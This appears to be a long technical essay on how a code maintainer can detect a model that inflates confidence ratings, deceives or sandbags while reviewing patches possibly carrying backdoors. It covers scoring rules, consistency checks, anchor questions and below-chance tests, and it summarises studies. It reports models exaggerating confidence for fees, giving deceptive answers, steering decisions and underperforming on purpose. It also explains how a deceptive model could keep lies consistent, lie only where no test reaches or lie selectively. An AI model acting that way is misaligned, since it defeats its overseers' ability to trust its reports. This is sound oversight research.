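The maintainer doesn't collect probabilities for their own sake. She merges a patch if its rating is high enough, so a model that wants the patch merged has something to set against its score. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, write the model's payoff as

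*V* = *w*_C × *S*(*r*, *p*) + *w*_A × *q*(*r*) × *R*

Here *S* is the expected score for reporting *r* when the true probability is *p*, *q*(*r*) is the chance of approval, and *R* is what the model gains from the approved action. The model's objective gives weight *w*_C to its score and *w*_A to approval.

Suppose first that the chance of approval rises smoothly with the rating. At the honest report the Brier score is flat but the chance of approval is still rising, so even a tiny interest in approval pushes the report upward. The best report is approximately

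*p* + (*w*_A / 2*w*_C) × *R* × *q*′(*p*)

where *q*′(*p*) is the slope of the approval curve. With *R* and the slope both equal to 1, the inflation is just *w*_A/(2*w*_C), so a model that cares a tenth as much about approval as about its score adds five percentage points. Under the logarithmic score the inflation is *w*_A/*w*_C times *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks towards zero for patches that are almost certainly clean or almost certainly not.

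With a sharp approval threshold, a model whose confidence is below the threshold either reports that confidence honestly or reports exactly the threshold. It reports the threshold if the value of approval, *w*_A*R*, is greater than the weight on its score, *w*_C, times the square of the gap between its confidence and the threshold. If the model is 85% sure and the threshold is 95%, the squared gap is 0.01, so the model inflates its report whenever *w*_A*R* is more than 1% of *w*_C.

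The "trilemma" of the title is that a model can't always choose the best action, report its true confidence and win approval if its confidence in some of its best actions is below the threshold. With a sharp threshold this is almost true by definition, since an honest report below the threshold leads to rejection. The formulas are more useful, because the maintainer can use them to compensate for inflated reports. If she wants only patches that are at least 90% likely to be clean, and approval is worth 0.0025 of the weight on the score, she should set the threshold at 90% plus the square root of 0.0025, which is 95%. A model that is at least 90% sure will then report at least 95%, and one that is less sure won't find it worthwhile to inflate its report that far. This stops working when approval is worth more than 0.01, because some patches below her standard would then get through even if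 she demanded 100%. She also has to know how much the model values approval, which she won't know if its aim is hidden.

Lovén and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to detect inflation grows with the inverse square of its size, as in the auditor's calculation above. At the top of the scale, however, the number grows only with the inverse of the size. If a model reports 100% when the truth is 98%, a single failure shows that the report was inflated, and the first failure takes about 50 cases on average to appear.

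#### What happens under selection

Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment with 540 combinations of six sample sizes, six weights on approval, three thresholds and five random seeds. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. For each question, the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest payoff, which combined a Brier score with a bonus for clearing the threshold. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, because its stated confidence was useless. In an earlier run, the model had stated 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers.

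Without the bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier loss. The loss was 41% higher with the largest bonus than without one. The selected confidences also clustered just above the threshold. On questions where the model's real success rate was below 70%, about 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when there was no selection. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

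This is good evidence that the payoff favours inflated reports, but no model in the experiment decided to inflate anything. The choice came from the researchers' formula, which used the correct answers. It is not yet known whether ordinary training on such a payoff would have the same effect.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The model had to choose between reporting high and low confidence. The researchers told it its true chance of success each time, so an overconfident report couldn't be an honest mistake. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail.

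There was no accuracy score in this game, so only concern for its reputation kept the agent from exaggerating. Reputation can't sustain full honesty, because if the user believed that the agent was always honest, she would blame every failure on bad luck, and the agent could then exaggerate without damaging its reputation. Reputation can also distort reports downward. The user sees how a task turns out only if she hands it over, so an agent that expects to fail can report low confidence to avoid being tested.

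The model's reports eliminated 68% of what the user could have gained from delegating. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, so she couldn't have recovered that part even if she had understood exactly how the model exaggerated.

#### Two remedies

Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions. In the one they call commitment, the maintainer decides in advance which cases the model may handle and sends the rest to a trusted reviewer. This also requires a mechanism that blocks the model if it breaks the rules. They assume such a mechanism exists because waiting to detect inflation from the record would be too slow.

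The other remedy is to have one model propose the action and a separate critic, which gains nothing from approval, supply the probability. The critic then scores best by reporting its honest probability. It needs as much knowledge as the proposer, however, and small errors matter more than its Brier loss suggests. If those errors double in size, about twice as many bad patches get through, but the loss stays small because it depends on the square of the error.

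Using a separate critic is the more promising remedy for the maintainer, but whether it works depends on where the unwanted aim came from. If developers reward one model for finished work and the critic only for accuracy, the critic has no incentive to inflate its probabilities. But if someone tampered with the model that both roles are built on, the critic may also try to get the backdoor merged.

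### Scoring a yes or no instead

Suppose the maintainer merges patches that are at least 90% likely to be clean, and the model is 82% sure that one is. Reporting 90% would get the patch merged and raise the model's expected Brier penalty by 0.08², or 0.0064 on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty for the same lie might be larger if the model had to answer yes or no.

Now suppose she asks for a verdict and gives 1 point for a correct yes, −9 for a wrong yes and 0 for a no. An honest model says yes only if its expected score, *p* − 9(1 − *p*), is above zero. This happens when *p* is above 0.9, which is her threshold. At 82%, a yes has an expected score of 0.82 − 1.62 = −0.8. The scores span 10 points, so the false yes loses an expected 0.08 of the range, 12.5 times as much as the inflated probability does.

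If the model's belief falls short of the threshold by *d*, the penalty for lying is *d* under the verdict rule and *d*² under the Brier score. Relative to each other, the penalties differ most for small lies. They are nearly equal if the model is almost certain that there is a backdoor.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging a verdict-type reward over every possible threshold gives a proper score for probabilities, which resembles the Brier score if all thresholds count equally. Inflating a reported probability from 82% to 90% gives the wrong answer only for thresholds between the two, and most of the score's weight is on other thresholds, whereas the verdict rule puts all its weight on the one threshold the maintainer uses.

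In return, she gives up the other information in the number. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) observes that a "yes" looks the same whether the model's belief is 0.55 or 0.95. Under her rule, a "no" could mean 89% or 2%, so she can't tell which rejected patches deserve a second look. Somebody with a 99% standard can't use her verdicts, and if she changes her standard, she has to ask again. The paper's pilot study had models bet fictional coins on their answers, and the size of the bet restored some of the missing information. Answers with bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, while those with tiny bets were much less reliable.

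Restricting the model to round numbers doesn't help much. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that, with a fixed list of allowed values, the best report under a proper score is still the allowed value just above or just below the model's true belief. If the allowed values are multiples of 10%, a model that is 82% sure should say 80%, but its expected score is only 0.006 worse if it says 90%.

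She can do better by asking for the probability and scoring it both ways. Any rating of 90% or more counts as a yes, and the model's score is the average of its Brier score and its verdict payment, with the payments divided by 10 to put them on the same scale. Honesty is optimal under each rule, so it is also optimal under the average. She still gets the probability, and inflating it from 82% to 90% now lowers the model's expected score by 0.043, nearly seven times as much as under the Brier score alone. None of these scoring rules deters a model that cares more about the merge than about its score, and under all of them a model whose belief is just below the threshold loses little by inflating it.

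### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far the report has affected what the maintainer does but not whether the patch is clean. Some forecasts, however, affect the event they predict. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers deciding from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, so an honest model could publish any of them. The expected Brier loss for an accurate forecast is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. A model that optimises its score would therefore choose 10% or 90%, leaving the bank either clearly safe or clearly in trouble.

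The same pull can make a forecast false. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) solves a case in which the true probability moves partway towards the forecast. Suppose a software project has a 70% chance of losing its main sponsor, and each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 70% raises the real chance by 0.2 points. Under the Brier score, the model's best forecast is 76.7%, which raises the real chance to 71.3%. This forecast is about five points too high, but its expected score is slightly better than that of an honest 70%. The model gains by making the outcome more predictable, so if the initial chance were below 50%, its forecast would be too low.

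For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that make the error as small as desired, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. These scores are impractical because they must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can remove the error. In a simulation with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

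Changing the training works better. After each forecast, the developer can adjust the next one towards what happened, without rewarding the model for influencing the outcome. Under suitable conditions this settles on a forecast that comes true, though which one depends on where training started. Chan suggests paying a fixed fee and penalising misreports found in audits. This restores honesty if the chance of failing an audit grows with the size of the misreport, but the auditor then needs some independent evidence of the true probability. Chan also concedes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

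#### Steering a choice between options

A forecaster can also influence events by talking the decision-maker out of an option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example by Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to the maintainer. She has two possible fixes for a bug. Fix A has a 50% chance of working and fix B has a 25% chance. She asks the model for both probabilities, tries the fix with the higher reported probability, and gives the model a logarithmic score on its prediction for that fix.

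If the model is honest, the decision-maker tries A, and the model expects a score of −0.69. If the model says that A has only a 20% chance of success, she tries B, and the model expects a better score of −0.56, because B's failure is easier to predict. Nobody finds out that the model lied about A, since she never tries it. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this for a single forecaster when the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

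Hudson responds by using two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the decision-maker towards the more predictable fix, because that raises both scores equally. Suppose also that she believes the more favourable forecast for each fix. If one model falsely says 20% for A and the other honestly says 50%, she tries A, and the liar's expected score is 0.22 lower than the honest model's. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best option and both models are honest about it. He also proves that, among scores that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that.

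In a toy simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, ordinary training produced models that steered the choice of action. They became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action and worse at predicting the outcomes of the alternatives. Models trained in zero-sum competition did not behave this way, and the same training largely removed the behavior from models that had already learned it.

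The proofs assume that both forecasters know the same things and care only about their scores. If both want fix B because it contains a backdoor, they can both understate A's chance of success and still get equal scores. The scheme also requires her to observe the outcome of the option she tries. If she can't, she can only score a model's report against other reports.

### How confident deceptive answers claim to be

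In practice, several current models give false answers and then, when asked, rate them as probably false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, to rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct ("belief") and how firmly they could defend it if challenged ("commitment"). Another model read the reasoning and labelled each answer as deceptive or not.

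When the researchers told the models to give false answers, average belief in the deceptive answers was only 0.05 to 0.12, while commitment was 0.21 to 0.52. Telling the models to report the highest confidence they could justify raised commitment, in one case from 0.44 to 0.85, but barely changed belief. In comparisons between two deceptive answers, readers preferred to follow the one with higher commitment 78% of the time.

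The pattern was weaker when the models deceived without being told to. In scenarios that put them under pressure, Qwen and GLM reported lower belief in their deceptive answers than in their honest ones. In a random pair of one deceptive and one honest answer, the deceptive one had the lower belief rating 86–88% of the time for Qwen and 72–83% for GLM, counting ties as half. Asad and colleagues also report a figure of 99%, but it includes answers given under instructions to lie, so some of it may reflect the difference in instructions. The lower ratings mostly persisted when the same model rated its answer in a new conversation without the original instructions.

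The maintainer could therefore learn something by asking, after a "yes", how likely that answer is to be true. But nothing in these tests depended on the belief rating. Arghal and colleagues' model, by contrast, earned a fee for sounding confident, and it exaggerated even though it had just been told the true probability. If the maintainer starts rejecting every patch that gets a low rating, she gives a deceptive model a reason to inflate that rating too.

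Some false answers get high ratings even without such a reason. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes/no questions wrongly whenever a harmless-looking trigger, such as a woman's name, appeared. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of them, a Qwen model, neither belief nor commitment ratings separated false answers from true ones much better than chance. These models may believe their answers and so not be lying, but the user still gets a confident false answer. An auditor who thought to group the record by users' names could find the problem by checking outcomes separately for those with women's names.

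## Consistency checks across linked questions

A consistency check needs only the model's own answers, whereas scoring a probability requires the maintainer to find out whether the patch had a backdoor, which may take months or never happen. For the check, she asks several questions whose true answers must fit together. If the model's answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, though she may not know which.

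### One lie among honest answers

Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to a patch containing a backdoor, but reports 10%. The maintainer has a test that tries to log in to the released program using strings taken from the patch. The test fails on 90% of patches with a backdoor and, because of unrelated bugs, on 5% of clean ones. The model has these failure rates, so its internal probability that the test will fail is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56.

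She asks about the backdoor, the test and combinations of the two, each in a separate conversation. In the table, B means the patch has a backdoor and F means the test fails. The last column shows what happens if the model lies only about the chance of B.

| Check | What must hold | Honest answers | With 0.1 reported for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(B) + P(not B) = 1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
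| Conjunction | P(B and F) is no more than P(B) or P(F), and at least P(B) + P(F) − 1 | 0.54 is between 0.16 and 0.56 | 0.54 is more than 0.1 |
| Conditional | P(B) × P(F if B) = P(B and F) | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, not 0.54 |
| Expected evidence | P(F) = P(B) × P(F if B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(F if not B) | 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56 | 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135, not 0.56 |

The lie breaks all four relations. She can see this without running the test or reading the patch.

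### Where the method came from

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checks like these for systems whose answers people can't judge directly. A tester chooses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then searches for cases where the system's answers break that relation. In chess, for example, rotating a board that has no pawns and no castling rights can't change who is winning. Yet Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human player, sometimes changed its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69% when the researchers rotated or mirrored a position. When they asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, it denied bail to 78 whom it then granted bail when their criminal records were made worse.

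Language models did badly at keeping their forecasts consistent. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 11% of cases. On a harder check, which applied Bayes' rule to four linked questions, its violations exceeded the same cutoff in 59% of cases.

Strong systems contradict themselves less often, so a tester may have to search for questions that expose contradictions. The chess engine Leela rarely made large errors on random positions, but a search that kept modifying the most promising positions found up to nine times as many. Fluri and colleagues suggested that consistency checks could expose lies, because they assumed that consistency is easier when telling the truth. They did not test this, and they warned that a model that passes simple checks may still be wrong.

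### Measuring a contradiction

No model's probabilities fit together perfectly, so a tester needs a measure of how badly they conflict. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, based theirs on arbitrage, which means combining bets so as to profit whatever happens. They imagine that the forecaster offers bets at its stated probabilities and changes its prices as a trader buys, following the logarithmic score. The measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. If the forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

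*V* = −2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) )

When *q* = 1 − *p*, the expression in brackets is *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1, so the profit *V* is zero. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, *V* is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the cutoff for failing a check. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their *V* is 0.057, because the same gap gives a larger profit near 0 or 1.

The expected-evidence check reduces to the same formula. In the maintainer's case, *p* is the reported 0.56 chance that the test fails, and *q* is the 0.865 chance that it passes, implied by the model's other answers. This gives *V* = 0.23, more than twenty times the cutoff.

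Small lies are much harder to detect. If a reported chance of a backdoor is wrong by *d*, the test result it implies is wrong by *d* × (0.9 − 0.05). In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, the gap between 0.56 and 0.135. If the model is 94% sure that a patch is clean and reports 95%, the implied test result is off by less than one percentage point and *V* is about 0.0002. For small gaps, *V* grows with the square of the gap, as the Brier penalty does, so this check is no better than the Brier penalty at deterring small distortions.

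A weak test also hides large lies. If the test failed on only 10% of backdoored patches, the lie would shift the implied result by 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points.

### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency could stand in for accuracy while outcomes were still unknown. The forecasters were models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, some of which reasoned in writing before they answered. The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All had known answers, but the events came after the forecasters' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into linked sets, and another model call removed sets whose questions didn't have the intended relation. Most forecasters then answered 5,000 sets covering ten relations, with each question in a separate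 query.

Forecasters that broke the conditional rule more often tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on the news questions. No other check reached 0.9. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so forecasters that broke it more often were, if anything, slightly more accurate on the news questions. Averaged over all ten checks, the arbitrage measure had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

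A useless forecaster can pass some checks more easily than others. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and expected-evidence checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

None of these forecasters had a reason to lie. The correlations are evidence that contradictions often accompany poor forecasts, but they don't show that consistent models are honest.

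#### Repairing one relation at a time

A developer could try to remove the contradictions. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini a question and some linked questions, then replaced its answer with the one produced by the arbitrage calculation. In their example, probabilities of 0.5 for a question and 0.6 for a paraphrase become about 0.55. The repaired forecaster was more consistent on the relations used for the repair, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

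Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar with a simpler method. They told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large errors on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large errors on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and on Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%.

If developers reward a model for passing known checks, it may learn to pass those checks and little else. A deceptive model would also get practice at making its false answers agree with each other. The maintainer learns more from checks that developers did not use in training.

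### Honest models contradict themselves too

More recent models still contradict themselves, though some do so only slightly. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three ranges. They then measured the guaranteed profit per dollar staked from a "Dutch book", a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. This profit equals the smallest *x* such that changing each answer by at most *x* would make the whole set coherent.

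In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the combined range. The first two answers add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the third. Raising each of the first two and lowering the third by about 1.1 points would make them consistent, so *x* is about 1.1 points. The average *x* over 100 cases was 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

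Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks mattered more, and its answers became less coherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee or a phone battery at 70%. The contradictions almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query. A model that sees the linked questions together can make its answers agree, so a tester looking for lies should ask them separately.

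Some models also tend to agree with whichever claim they are shown. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, studied simulations in which small models repeatedly update a probability after seeing their neighbours' probabilities. They replaced each claim with its opposite and every probability *p* with 1 − *p*, so the two answers should have added up to 1. Qwen3-4B's answers added up to 1.18 on average. Two other small models also failed this check on simpler cases with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. In those cases, switching to the opposite claim caused two to ten times as much disagreement as paraphrasing the claim.

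Imel and Qi tried averaging the answers to the two wordings. If a model gives a patch a 70% chance of being clean and a 48% chance of having a backdoor, the second answer implies a 52% chance of being clean, so the average is 61%. For any one pair, the averaged answer's Brier score can't be worse than the mean of the two original scores. But when later rounds of the simulation used the averaged answers, only one of the three models ended up more accurate than it had been with the better of its two original wordings.

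Averaging could also hide a lie. In the first row of the maintainer's table, the model gave 0.1 for a backdoor and 0.4 for no backdoor, which implies 0.6 for a backdoor. The average, 0.35, is closer to the model's real belief but no longer shows the contradiction. The maintainer should record the gap before she averages.

Honest models also contradict themselves, which causes many false alarms. On the questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models in 2024, failed 58% of negation checks at the 0.01 cutoff. If 1 report in 100 were deceptive and honest reports failed that often, a check that caught every deceptive report would still be wrong about more than 98% of the reports it flagged. The maintainer can reduce false alarms by first measuring how much a model contradicts itself on harmless questions and setting her cutoff above that. A 42-point gap would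 still stand out for GPT-OSS-120B, but she might mistake a deliberate shift of a few points for the effect of an irrelevant remark about coffee.

### The same questions with yes/no answers

Now suppose that she accepts only yes or no, with yes meaning "more likely than not". The model again lies only about the backdoor:

- Does the patch have a backdoor? No. (The honest answer is yes, at 60%.)
- Will the test fail? Yes.
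- If there is a backdoor, will the test fail? Yes.
- If there is no backdoor, will the test fail? No.

An honest reviewer could give all four of these answers, even though they look odd together. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance of a backdoor and that the test fails on 90% of backdoored patches and 40% of clean ones. The chance that the test fails is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the honest answers are no, yes, yes and no. If the maintainer treated each yes or no as a certainty, she would catch the liar, but she would also wrongly accuse this reviewer.

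She can recover some of the lost information if she already knows how reliable the test is. With failure rates of 90% and 5%, the test is more likely than not to fail only if the chance of a backdoor is above 53%, so the model's first two answers contradict each other. But if the model believed the chance of a backdoor was 52%, it could tell the same lie and answer the question about the test honestly without contradicting itself.

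Yes/no answers work better when one strictly implies another. If the model says that the constant on line 212 never reaches the released program, but also that deleting it would change a login in that program, the conflict is clear without probabilities.

### What a consistent lie costs

The main objection to consistency checks is that a deceptive model can give false answers that are consistent with each other. A model that claims a 10% chance of a backdoor can also claim a 90% chance that there is none and a 9% chance that there is a backdoor and the test fails. If it then predicts the required 13.5% chance that the test fails, its answers pass every check in the table.

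But that last number, 13.5%, is a forecast about a test that anyone can run, and the model's private estimate of the chance of failure is 56%. If it tells the same lie about ten similar patches, its answers imply one or two failures, while its private estimate implies five or six. If 13.5% were right, five or more failures would occur in only about one of every 160 such sets of ten. The maintainer could therefore catch the lie without learning which patches had backdoors.

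The test also helps with containment on a single patch. By the model's own figures, a failed test raises the chance of a backdoor from 10% to 0.09 / 0.135, or 67%, so she won't merge the patch. If the test passes, the chance that the patch is clean is 98.8% by the same figures, which is high enough for her to merge it, but only 86% by the model's real beliefs. If those beliefs are right, the test fails and blocks the merge 56% of the time, even if she never suspects a lie.

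The model could instead give the honest 56% for the test and lie about how often clean patches fail. To make the numbers fit, it would have to say 52% rather than 5%. She can disprove that by running the test on patches she knows are clean.

A consistent lie can therefore be exposed only if it leads to a false prediction that someone can check. A deceptive model that accounts for this will tend to lie about things that no available test can reveal.

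### Consistent with something false

Some researchers hoped that consistency would be a distinctive mark of truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) applied this idea to models' internal activity rather than their answers. The method trains a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to be confident and to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. The training uses no labels for which statements are true, because it relies on the assumption that few features other than truth behave this way.

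In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can meet these requirements perfectly by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. It gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for questions that have the property, and the reverse for the rest, so each pair adds up to 1 and the probe is always confident. In one experiment, they ended each film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", and many of the probes learned to tell which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. In another, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion.

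The proof concerns probes, but the answers a model states have the same problem. A model that always gives Alice's view can be just as consistent as one that gives its own. Likewise, a deceptive reviewer can keep its lies consistent by answering every question as if it were an honest reviewer who believed the patch was clean.

#### The linearity test

A result from theoretical computer science shows what many consistency checks can prove. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for programs that are supposed to compute a linear function, meaning that *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*). The tester picks *x* and *y* at random and checks whether the program's answers for *x*, *y* and *x* + *y* satisfy the equation.

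To apply it here, suppose the login module has 20 functions, and someone may have tampered with some of them. The maintainer can ask the model whether any given set of functions contains an odd number of tampered ones. She picks two sets at random and makes a third from the functions that are in exactly one of them. A tampered function in both sets adds two to their combined count, so it doesn't affect whether that count is odd. The true answer for the third set is therefore "yes" when the true answer for exactly one of the first two is "yes", and "no" otherwise.

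If the model's answers pass this check with probability 1 − *ε*, then some list of tampered functions gives the same answers on at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of all possible sets. The proof uses the correlation between the model's answers and the answers each possible list would give, where 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. The squares of these correlations add up to 1, so the sum of their cubes can't be larger than the largest correlation. The chance of passing is ½ plus half the sum of the cubes, so the largest correlation must be at least 1 − 2*ε*, which means agreement on at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the sets.

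The theorem guarantees that some list fits the answers, but that list may be wrong. Answers based on any of the roughly one million possible lists pass every time. One of those lists is empty, so a model can pass by answering "even" to every question, which amounts to claiming that nobody tampered with anything.

However, the links make a small lie harder to hide. Suppose someone tampered with function 12, and the model lies only when a question asks about function 12 alone. The maintainer can pick a random set of the other functions and ask about it twice, in separate conversations, once with function 12 added and once without. The answers should differ only if function 12 was tampered with, and neither question singles out function 12. To hide the lie, the model has to give false answers about every set that contains function 12, which is half of all possible sets.

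### Anchor questions

To rule out a consistent but false story, the maintainer needs some facts that don't come from the model. She can mix anchor questions, whose true answers she knows or can find out, with the questions she can't check.

Links and anchors work best together. Suppose she can check a random 10% of the answers. If a lie requires one false answer, she has a 10% chance of finding it. If the links mean the lie requires 20 false answers, her chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Random anchors would be even more effective in the example with 20 functions, because a lie about function 12 makes half of the answers false, so ten anchors would catch it 99.9% of the time. But to know the true answer for a set that contains function 12, she would usually have to examine function 12 herself, which would make it unnecessary to ask the model. The best anchors are facts that depend on the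 hidden answer but are easier to find out, such as the result of the login test.

Even a test made entirely of anchor questions may not show why a model got one wrong. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, gave 16 models lists of invented people and their contacts, then asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. In the same conversation, they asked a simpler question about part of the chain. One score measured how often a model got the long question wrong but the simple one right. Another measured whether it did better when the true answer was yes or when it was no, with reversed questions to cancel out any preference for the word "yes". For most models, both scores rose as the chains got longer.

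Wu and colleagues say that neither score alone proves deception. Guessing on hard questions can produce a high score on the first, and a consistent false belief can do so on the second. They treat high scores on both as strong evidence of deception. But a model that follows short chains correctly and assumes long ones are complete would also score high on both, without trying to mislead.

Anchors about other patches can also miss a model that lies selectively. The maintainer could plant backdoors in some patches and see whether the model reports them. A model that wants one particular contributor's backdoor merged has no reason to lie about hers, and reporting them would make it look trustworthy. It may also recognise them as tests. She therefore learns more from anchors about the suspect patch, especially if she chooses them after the model has given its rating.

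### Comparing ratings with decisions

She can also check whether the model's ratings agree with its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate context, they gave each model the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient, then its choice of whether to diagnose should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Among patients whom it rated 30% likely to be ill, for example, those it chose to diagnose should be ill no more often than the others. This must hold however bad the model considers a wrong diagnosis, so the researchers didn't have to know its preferences. A second test checked whether the model chose to diagnose more often as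 the stated probability rose.

In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the choices contained information that the stated probabilities left out, though usually not much. Adding the choice to the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The choices mostly moved with the probabilities, and only one combination clearly failed the second test.

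The maintainer could do the same with her records. Suppose the model rates many patches 95% likely to be clean, and in separate conversations she asks whether it would install each one on a server that it depended on. If the patches it says it wouldn't install turn out to have backdoors more often than the others, its answers about installing contain information about backdoors that its ratings don't. This doesn't prove deception, because the model may have reasoned differently about the two questions.

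A model can also pass by telling the same lie in both places. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. Separate contexts stop a model from looking up its earlier answers, but every copy has the same weights and reads the same patch, so each can arrive at the same plan, such as treating this contributor's patches as clean, without communicating. The maintainer can hide the contributor's name and change the style of the code in some of the conversations. If the rating then changes, that is a warning sign. But this doesn't help if the model recognises the backdoor itself, because she can't hide the backdoor from a model she has asked to look for it.

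## Patterns across many short answers

A large batch of short answers can be informative even when the answers are not logically related. The maintainer might use such a batch to measure how well the model spots backdoors. A model trying to get a particular backdoor merged has a reason to do badly on this test, because a reviewer known for missing backdoors can miss another without arousing suspicion. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

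### Scoring worse than chance

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. In a forced-choice test, the psychologist shows the patient a series of pictures, then pairs each one with a new picture and asks which of the two the patient has seen before. A patient who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing. On 100 pairs, a guesser has about a 0.2% chance of scoring 35 or less. A score that low suggests that the patient knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

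The maintainer could show the model pairs of code samples, each with a backdoor planted in one sample, and ask which sample has it. Two options suit this test better than ten because a guesser would get 20 two-option questions all wrong about once in a million tries, but would get 20 ten-option questions all wrong 12% of the time.

The test only catches respondents who answer wrongly more often than a guesser would. A model that knows all 100 answers can get 50 wrong on purpose and score the same as a typical guesser. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, notes that below-chance scores are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests. An honest model can also score below chance if it is systematically wrong. For example, if the backdoors are in tidy code and the clean samples are messy, a model that mistakes tidiness for safety will keep choosing the wrong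 sample.

Cacioli told three small models to deliberately perform as if they were much weaker, and gave them 500 ten-option exam questions in each of four subjects. The lowest score across the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. But they could avoid right answers when told more specifically to pick the least likely option. Both then scored below 10% in most subjects, and Qwen scored 2.4% in economics.

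The third model, Llama-3-8B, did underperform, by favouring the middle of the list. It chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26% of the time. Cacioli measured how evenly the model spread its answers using entropy, scaled so that 1 means it uses all ten positions equally often and 0 means it always uses the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.977 to 0.793. On physics questions where E was correct, it scored 33 points higher than when answering honestly.

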